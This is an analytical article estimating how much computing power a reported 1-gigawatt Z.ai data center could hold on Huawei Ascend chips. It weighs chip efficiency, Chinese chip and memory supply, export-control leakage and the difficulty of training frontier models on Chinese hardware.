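Feith rejected another standard, American companies' share of China's chip market. Supporters of chip sales often treat a high share as a success, but he argued that selling China as many chips as possible would help its companies train better models and export their own AI systems.

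The Z.ai site would do little to change Feith's totals, even if it were full, because its chips would come from China's production and any complete count would already include them. In Harithas's view, the site could matter much more because it might give one lab many of those chips. Feith and Harithas agree that the overall gap is large but disagree about whether it is the right measure to focus on.

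Even "falling further behind" depends on the measure. In a separate analysis of Huawei's chip supply, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On those figures, Huawei's chips would improve much less than Nvidia's, but the ratio between the two companies' total output would still halve.

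## How much computing can a gigawatt of Chinese chips do?

Outsiders can estimate whether a gigawatt of Chinese chips is frontier-scale compute because they know roughly how much power Huawei's chips need and how fast they run. If Z.ai filled its site with Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, it would have the equivalent of 340,000 to 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a quarter to a third of what the largest American data center has now. With the newer Ascend 950, it would have the equivalent of well under 300,000.

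These figures assume that the chips are Huawei's. Chips from Cambricon or Alibaba would give different totals.

### From electricity to H100e

The first step is to convert site power into IT power, which is what remains for the computers after cooling and electrical losses. Power-usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of site power to IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. At 1.4, a site that draws 1,000 megawatts has about 714 megawatts for its computers.

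The next step is to divide the IT power by the power each installed chip needs. An installed chip needs much more than the rated power on its specification sheet, because the server around it also contains ordinary processors, storage and network links, and additional switches connect the servers. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to allow for this equipment, a factor it took from Nvidia's H100 servers. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so each one needs nearly 1.3 kilowatts of IT power.

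Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each in H100e gives the total. Epoch AI bases that speed on peak 8-bit operations per second. The whole chain is:

H100e = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per installed chip × speed per chip

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that every rack is full and every chip runs at its peak, which no real training run achieves.

### Ascend and Blackwell compared

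Nvidia's B300 is a Blackwell-generation chip. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same processor but different memory. Memory bandwidth in the table is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The efficiency figures come from the data centers discussed below.

| Chip | Speed (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Efficiency (H100e per kilowatt of IT power) |
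|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | about 0.5 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | unknown |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | about 0.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 | about 1.2 |

In 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is about 3.3 times as fast as Huawei's 910C and five times as fast as Huawei's 950. The research firm SemiAnalysis likewise put the 910C at a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip. In 4-bit arithmetic, which labs can use to run models more cheaply, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. Published ratios between Nvidia and Huawei chips vary partly because analysts pick different number formats.

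The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with the B300 having twice as much as the 950DT. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. H100e doesn't count memory bandwidth. Huawei has no official price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI guesses about $20,000, half the price of a B300. If that guess is right, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 still does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

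Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which uses more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and draws 559 kilowatts, according to Shilov's article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell chips and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much computing but uses nearly four times the power, so Nvidia's does 2.3 times as much computing per watt.

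### Why the 950 is slower than the 910C

The 950 is newer than the 910C but has only about two-thirds of its speed, mainly because it contains less silicon. Each chip has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The 910C's dies are about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950's are about 400, or 60% of the area. So the 950 is slightly faster per square millimeter.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because of manufacturing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. One defect can ruin a die, so the share of good dies falls exponentially with die area. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of the 665-square-millimeter dies would be free of defects, compared with 45% of the 400-square-millimeter ones, so the smaller die would yield about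 1.7 times as much usable silicon from the same wafers. Huawei seems to have accepted slower chips so that it could make more of them. Epoch AI had earlier written that the specifications of China's hardware were catching up with the West's, but the 950's were a step back.

Huawei designed two versions because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR, which was in mass production in early 2026, probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops. That gives it half the 910C's bandwidth. Huawei designed it for "prefill", the part of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, because prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip moves. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei planned to release it in the fourth quarter of 2026.

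The 950DT was probably not yet available in quantity when Bloomberg reported in July that part of Z.ai's site was running, and the 950PR is poorly suited to training. If the working part uses Huawei chips and trains models, as Bloomberg's source said the site would, the chips are most likely 910Cs.

### The Horinger study

Epoch's study of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is the best evidence on how much compute a Chinese data center gets from its power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch estimated the site's compute without going inside.

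Epoch bought high-resolution satellite images and looked at the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much IT power a building can support. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. Epoch excluded them because AI servers need more cooling, since they tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

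Epoch then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. Another shows colored "ghosts" around the fans, which indicate that the fans were turning when the satellite passed over. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, and Epoch expects the fourth to open in December 2026.

Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts. Their cooling could support more, but Epoch assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the district. Any estimate for Z.ai's site should allow for a similar share of empty racks, since even Huawei apparently doesn't fill its buildings.

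The weakest part of the study is its identification of the chips, which satellite images can't show. Epoch inferred the chip types from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. By this method, the first building has a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

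An Alibaba data center shows how much the choice of chip matters. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that the site has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e, because it uses Nvidia's much slower H20. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated about 130,000 H100e for the same site, and it presumably lowered the figure because it changed its view of what was inside. If specialists with satellite images can change an estimate by a factor of four, the amount of computing is very uncertain when a report gives only "a gigawatt".

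### A gigawatt, worked through

Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for 113,000 chips, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Its computing capacity is 81,000 H100e, or about 476 H100e per megawatt.

These ratios depend partly on Epoch's assumptions about chip efficiency, which it used to convert power to compute, but they agree with other evidence. The CloudMatrix 384 draws 1.46 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), on another campus in Inner Mongolia that probably uses 910Cs, implies 557 H100e per megawatt, which is 17% higher. The wide interval around the Horinger total applies only partly to the ratio, because some of it comes from uncertainty about the campus's power, which here is fixed at a gigawatt.

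If Z.ai has 1 gigawatt of IT power and fills it with chips in the same proportions as Horinger, it will have about 665,000 chips, equivalent to about 476,000 H100s. That many chips would be over 40% of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The gigawatt is more likely to be total site power, since designed capacity normally includes cooling. With a PUE of 1.4, the site would have 714 megawatts of IT power, enough for 475,000 chips with the computing power of 340,000 H100s. A very efficient operator with a PUE of 1.2 would have the equivalent of 397,000 H100s. If Z.ai filled only 76% of its racks, as Epoch assumes for Horinger, a PUE of 1.4 would give it the equivalent of about 260,000.

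The best guide to how much computing the Ascend 950 can do per megawatt is the next building at Horinger, which Epoch expects to open in February 2028. Epoch projects that the building will hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs and add 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e. That works out to 1.8 kilowatts per chip and about 274 H100e per megawatt.

| What fills the gigawatt | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 1 GW of IT power | 665,000 | 476,000 |
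| Ascend 910C, 1 GW of site power | 475,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 1 GW of IT power | 563,000 | 274,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 1 GW of site power | 402,000 | 196,000 |

Choosing the newer 950DT over the 910C would therefore reduce Z.ai's compute by more than 40% on paper. But a gigawatt of 950DTs has slightly more memory bandwidth than a gigawatt of 910Cs, which would suit a company that plans to use most of its capacity to serve customers.

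All of these totals are for a full site, but the reported facts are also consistent with a nearly empty one. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, the minimum size in Bloomberg's report, needs about 15 megawatts, or 1.5% of a gigawatt, and provides 7,600 H100e. Bloomberg's source spoke only of "several" clusters. Five of the minimum size would need 75 megawatts, and filling even 714 megawatts would take 47, though each cluster could be much larger than the minimum.

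Reports about DeepSeek show a similar gap. According to Oladimeji (2026), Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a 1-gigawatt data center at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and hoped to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) later reported a plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. If both reports describe the same site, those chips would need about 284 megawatts, less than a third of the gigawatt. They would provide roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has today.

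### The same gigawatt in the United States

The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI now lists it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and computing power equivalent to 1,475,000 H100 chips, or about 1,184 H100 equivalents per megawatt.

Epoch AI's pages give different figures for Colossus 2 because the data center is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page from August 2026, lists 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye's finding that Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2 matches those August figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists the database's latest update as November 23, and on the current figures Horinger has about 5.5% as much compute as Colossus 2.

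The estimate for Colossus 2 is also more reliable than the one for Horinger, because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in the filing for its share offering. One cluster has about 110,000 Blackwell processors and draws 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip for the servers alone. A Blackwell chip therefore uses more power than an Ascend 910C, but it does over three times as much arithmetic.

Other American sites with recent chips have similar ratios. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta about 1,210 and Meta's Prometheus about 1,140. Some American sites have lower ratios. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic with its own Trainium chips, has about 790. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) implies about 810 for an older SpaceX site with a mix of Nvidia generations.

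At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of Ascend 910Cs does about 40% as much computing as a gigawatt at Colossus 2, and a gigawatt of 950DTs does 23%. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Z.ai would need about 3.1 gigawatts of IT power. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where a gigawatt of either Ascend chip has 55% to 60% as much as a gigawatt of Blackwells.

China has abundant electricity, so inefficient chips needn't stop it from building large sites. Shilov thinks power use is the last thing Huawei's customers will worry about. But the chips' inefficiency makes it misleading to compare Chinese and American data centers by gigawatts, as readers of the July headlines were likely to do.

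The second step of the strong argument, that a gigawatt of Chinese chips is frontier-scale compute, would have been true about a year ago but is false now. According to Epoch's June 2026 data, the largest single site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 470,000 in December 2025, and the record had been doubling every seven months. Horinger as it is today would have held the record in August 2024. A full Z.ai site with a gigawatt of IT power and 910C chips would have just about held it in December 2025. If the gigawatt is site power, the site's 340,000 H100e would have been a record only until October 2025.

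### How a full site would rank in China

A full site would still be exceptional in China. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across the country's main data center hubs and looked closely at the leading candidates. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the VNET campus at Ulanqab, which Epoch thinks ByteDance may use, and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. The VNET campus has 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e. Z.ai's site would have 340,000 H100e, nearly three times as much as the VNET campus and four times as much as Horinger.

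Such a site would be hard to hide from anyone who knew where to look. Horinger's four AI buildings can each support about 70 megawatts on average, so a site with 714 megawatts of IT power would need around ten such buildings, all with dense cooling equipment. Epoch finds candidates partly through news reports, and Z.ai's data center had been in the news for more than three months when the study came out. However, nobody has published the data center's location, and Epoch says its coverage is incomplete. In September its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The failure to find a giant Z.ai site is therefore moderate evidence that no full one exists.

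The pace of construction at other sites supports the same conclusion. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and almost three years later the campus had 170 megawatts in use, even though its owner designs the chips. VNET began clearing land at Ulanqab in March 2024 and had 221 megawatts by December 2025. Epoch doesn't expect that campus to reach 700 megawatts until late 2027. It is part of a program to build three "gigawatt-class" clusters by 2036, and the Chinese reports of July 21 used almost the same label for Z.ai's site.

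Bloomberg's description of the site as one of the largest built by a Chinese AI company could still be true. At Horinger's ratio, about 260 megawatts of working 910Cs would match the VNET campus, so Z.ai could have one of the largest AI data centers in China even with nearly two-thirds of its racks empty.

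## Can China make enough chips to fill such sites?

A 1-gigawatt site would need about 665,000 Ascend 910C chips if the gigawatt covers only IT power, or 475,000 if it includes cooling. Huawei makes AI chips on roughly that scale, but many other Chinese companies want them too. Memory is the main limit on how many more Huawei can make.

### Processor dies

Each 910C contains two processor dies. SMIC prints dies for Huawei on 300-millimeter silicon wafers. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on each wafer, but most of them don't work.

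Analysts disagree about what share of the dies work. CSIS's sources put it at 20% in early 2025, or about 16 working dies per wafer. The Financial Times reported 40%, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure. CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work but run slowly. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated about 30%. For comparison, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to a similar process at Taiwan's TSMC in 2020.

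One reason for the low yield is that SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It has to use an older kind and print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and makes defects more likely. Even so, it can't match the density of TSMC's chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

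A shortage of American equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip, rather than a shortage of lithography machines, limited the number of wafers SMIC could make. CSIS found that SMIC had bought enough of the older Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month before the Netherlands restricted them. The shortage of inspection tools also hurt yield, because engineers need them to find out what is going wrong.

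SMIC apparently got around much of this shortage. Two Chinese companies had bought American machines after telling the sellers they would use them only to make older chips. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC acquired those machines, along with others from a Huawei plant, by early 2025. At that point it expected to increase its 7-nanometer production from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of the year.

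Those wafers also have to supply Huawei's phones, laptops and network equipment, as well as SMIC's other customers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that SMIC gave Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity because much smaller phone processors were better business. By July 2026 SMIC's main 7-nanometer process was running at more than 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has acknowledged that China's advanced plants can't meet the demand for both phone and AI chips, Huxiu reported in October.

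### Memory and packaging

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Huawei stockpiled. China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has only begun to make HBM.

Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report from October that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, an advanced version of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT would get only about 30% to 40% as much usable memory as SK Hynix from the same number of wafers. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, says CXMT decided to go ahead anyway because China is short of memory, while the country faces restrictions on importing critical equipment.

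In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the dies and memory side by side on a silicon base with very dense wiring. CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step in early 2025, and Epoch assumes 80%. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight stacks of scarce memory. But China is strongest at this stage, because foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to Chinese firms for decades.

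CSIS's figures imply that a wafer with 80 dies has 16 good ones, enough for eight 910Cs, of which six survive packaging. The 665,000 chips for a full gigawatt would need about 110,000 wafers. Making those would take SMIC's entire 7-nanometer output for five and a half months at the early 2025 rate, or just over two months at the planned rate of 50,000 wafers a month.

Memory is much scarcer. Epoch estimates that Chinese-made HBM can support only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. SMIC's disputed yield therefore matters less for now than it might seem.

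### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It compared other analysts' estimates and relied most on SemiAnalysis, which had published the most detail. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and 910C. The US Commerce Department estimated just 200,000, but Epoch thinks this may cover only chips made entirely within China.

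For 2026, Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. Its median estimate is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, which CXMT could supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM stockpiled before the US controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

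For the 910C, for example, Epoch starts with the stockpile of about 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese companies had built up by the end of 2024, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 7.6 million, allowing for packaging losses, which leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more chips. Epoch then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 chips and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026.

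Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported plan, so half of the total doesn't depend on Epoch's count of memory. Epoch inferred the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung chip distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, though that report may reflect the same Huawei plans.

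The estimate for Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. In late November, two months after Epoch published its analysis, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. If CXMT and XMC supplied none in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 1.26 million chips.

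Epoch converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about one-seventh of the performance. Huawei's entire output for the year would provide only 60% of the computing power that SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has.

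### Could Z.ai have filled its site?

A gigawatt of IT power would take 44% of the Ascend chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the gigawatt includes cooling, it would take 32%.

These percentages understate how hard the site was to fill, because most of Huawei's 2026 chips came too late or were the wrong kind. Given Epoch's four-month lag between sale and use, the chips running in July had probably been sold by March. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of that month. Z.ai would have needed 73% of them for a gigawatt of IT power, or 52% for a gigawatt that includes cooling.

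Many of those chips had already gone to other data centers. Huawei's own site at Horinger uses about 105,000, and the VNET campus at Ulanqab would need about 160,000 to reach its estimated computing power. If Z.ai had 665,000, the three sites would have about 930,000, more than Huawei had sold in total. If Epoch's estimates are right, it is therefore close to impossible that Z.ai has a full gigawatt of 910Cs running. If Z.ai had 475,000, the three sites would have over 80% of the supply, which is possible but very unlikely.

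A full site also looks unlikely from Huawei's own figures. On September 17 the company said it had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910Cs, according to Huxiu. If these are the 384-chip systems that Huawei sells as CloudMatrix, they contain at least 384,000 chips. Z.ai would need 1,240 to 1,730 of these systems to fill its site. Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller servers, so this count is incomplete.

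Z.ai couldn't have used the 950DT instead, because it wasn't due until the last quarter of 2026. Even on the smaller reading of a gigawatt, the site would need 402,000 of them, more than the 320,000 Epoch expects for the whole year. The 950PR was available earlier and is more plentiful, but it would mainly help Z.ai serve customers.

The smaller claims in Bloomberg's story are easy to believe. Five clusters of 10,000 chips would take less than 6% of the 910Cs sold by March, and Z.ai could have matched Horinger with about 11% of them.

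All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would use between two and three gigawatts of IT power, assuming the 950PR needs about as much power as the 950DT. China could therefore fill a few sites like Z.ai's a year, but only if Huawei sold almost nothing to anyone else.

### How Chinese are the chips?

A chip designed in China can still have its most important parts made by foreign companies. When investigators took apart one of Huawei's 910C chips, they found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

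TSMC should not have been making dies for Huawei, which was already under US export controls. Huawei bought them through other companies, including, according to Epoch, a shell company called Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million dies this way, while SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million.

These numbers are large compared with Huawei's sales. By March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, which have two dies each, and 600,000 of its 910B chips, which have one. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 3.2 million working dies. TSMC could have supplied between 60% and 90% of them.

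Huawei built up most of its stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US government planned to restrict HBM exports to China, but the rule didn't take effect until December. Chinese companies bought as much as they could in the meantime. CSIS calls the delay an "egregious failure."

If Z.ai's site runs on 910Cs, much of its computing power probably comes from parts obtained through two mistakes in enforcing or timing the controls. The site would then be evidence that the controls leaked in 2024, but poor evidence that China can now make such chips without foreign help, which is what matters for the claim that sanctions no longer hinder Chinese labs.

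It also makes the site harder to repeat. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026. Of the year's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and those chips provide over 40% of the computing power. The other 990,000 could have Chinese memory and processor dies, but three-quarters of them are 950PRs.

A dealer in China would probably also need a US license to sell Z.ai a 910C with TSMC dies, because Z.ai is on the Entity List. US officials would probably struggle to enforce this inside China.

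### Cambricon, Alibaba and the rest

Z.ai could also have bought chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. The best documented is Cambricon, a Beijing company. Epoch estimates from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, up from 25,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was targeting 500,000 AI chips for 2026.

The Siyuan 590 has only about 0.26 H100e of computing power, so Cambricon's 2025 sales amounted to 29,000 H100e. Half a million chips of the same speed would add 130,000 H100e, about 15% of Huawei's expected output. The total could be higher because Cambricon planned to start mass production of a faster chip, the Siyuan 690, in the second half of the year.

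Less is known about Baidu, Biren and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, which Epoch's sales data don't cover. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000% in a year, to US$183.9 million in the first half of 2026. The growth rate is so high mainly because Biren had sold very little a year earlier. If its chips cost about as much as Cambricon's did in 2025, roughly US$8,500 each, that revenue would represent about 22,000 chips.

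Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. China's total for 2026 would then be about 1.1 million H100e, including 220,000 from other companies. Hart puts Huawei's projected share of China's AI chip market at about 60%. Even if that were its share of Chinese production, the total would be only about 1.5 million H100e, roughly what Colossus 2 alone has.

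The other companies' chips also only partly add to the total supply. SMIC makes the Siyuan 590 on the same 7-nanometer process it uses for Huawei, and the chip needs 80 gigabytes of HBM. As Chinese chipmakers use up their foreign stockpiles, they will increasingly compete for the same wafers and memory. CSIS's sources thought Huawei had enough influence over SMIC to limit how much capacity its rivals got.

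### Signs of shortage

Demand for Chinese AI chips exceeded supply in the second half of 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs. In September Huawei put off selling its AI chips widely abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, confirmed in October that supply was far short of domestic needs and urged his suppliers to increase production and speed it up.

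Prices also rose. Quotes for the 950DT went up by 20% to 50% in two months, according to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about US$12,000). The main reason was the cost of high-bandwidth memory. The export controls explain only part of the increase, because memory is in short supply worldwide. Epoch notes that even Nvidia is reducing the amount in a future chip.

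Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions in July is weaker evidence about chip production, because the company had just released its Kimi K3 model. A successful launch can bring a lab in any country more demand than its chips can serve, although a Chinese lab has fewer ways to get more chips quickly.

The competition for supply is clearer from DeepSeek's reported plan to use 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of all those Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek may receive many of its chips in 2027 or later, however. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) treats the plan as confirmation that China has moved from planning data centers to building them, but a reported plan can't confirm that.

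A company can gain market share because its competitor has left, so Huawei's growing share isn't necessarily a sign that China is overcoming the controls, though some coverage presents it as one. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were overtaking Nvidia in their home market, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected their share to keep growing. But Xu said that Huawei had probably passed Nvidia in China while complaining that he couldn't get enough chips.

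### The case for optimism

The best argument that China can fill more gigawatt sites is that its chip production is growing fast. By Epoch's estimates, Huawei made about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. At that pace, a site that needs 44% of one year's output would need less than a quarter of the next year's.

Memory production is growing too. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities, which could ease one of the main limits on Chinese AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this "risk production", which means making chips before the process is fully proven, and said mass production could follow in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of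 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

Some skeptics have understated Huawei's position. McGuire wrote that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch's figure for Huawei's 2025 production would be 53 million H100e, more than twice what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. McGuire must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production, perhaps one that left out chips with foreign parts.

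But the number of chips has grown faster than the computing power they provide. Epoch's estimates for Huawei rise from 180,000 H100e in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025 and 880,000 in 2026. Growth in computing power slowed from nearly threefold to about 1.7-fold because Huawei is replacing the 910C with the slower 950, even though the number of chips grew slightly faster in the second year than in the first.

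Growth will become even harder when the foreign stockpile runs out. To replace the computing power of 2026's 430,000 910Cs, Huawei would need about 650,000 more 950DTs. Chinese memory makers would have to supply nearly four times as much HBM as Epoch expects from them in 2026 just to make up for the loss. CXMT's planned sixfold increase in capacity could cover that, but only if its yields hold up as production grows and Huawei keeps most of the memory for itself.

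## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese chips?

Chinese companies have trained very large models from scratch on Chinese chips, but none of the well-supported cases involved a frontier model. People arguing about Z.ai's data center most often cite the claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence for that claim is much weaker, and some details in Z.ai's own technical report count against it.

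### Pretraining, post-training and inference

"Trained on Chinese chips" can refer to very different amounts of computation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. A common estimate is that this takes six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and most large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters each time. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and its base model learned from 28.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

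Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant or coding agent. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, and is the same kind of work as inference.

A lab could therefore pretrain a model on Nvidia chips, do the rest on Ascends, and truthfully say it developed the model with Chinese chips.

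### Why training is harder than inference

A company serving users can run many separate copies of a model, so a broken machine affects only the requests it was handling. In pretraining, all the chips work on one copy. They have to combine their results after every step, and in a mixture-of-experts model they also send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

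Weaker chips make this worse because a lab needs more of them. Suppose each chip fails once in five years. A cluster of 10,000 then has a failure about every four and a half hours, while a cluster of 40,000 has one every 66 minutes. If each failure costs half an hour of restarting and repeated work, the first cluster loses a tenth of its time and the second loses nearly a third. (These numbers are invented, and good engineering can shorten the interruptions.)

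Memory is another constraint. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it keeps gradients and other running totals as well as the model. In this setup, a model of GLM-5's size needs about 12 terabytes, the entire memory of nearly 190 chips with 64 gigabytes each. For inference, Z.ai compressed GLM-5 to fit on a single Huawei server.

The compression used 8-bit and 4-bit integers, which work well for running a finished model. Training needs numbers that can be very large or very small, so labs use floating-point formats. DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that needs half the memory of a 16-bit one. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) notes that the Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 natively, although the newer 950 series does.

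Huawei's software is also less mature. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, includes a compiler, a library of basic operations and the code that lets chips exchange data. An adapter translates programs written in PyTorch, the standard framework for building models, into CANN operations. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM, a popular program for running trained models, needs a separate Ascend version that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

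That study concerned inference, which is easier than training. A bug in serving software usually shows up quickly, while a bug in training software can ruin weeks of work before anyone notices.

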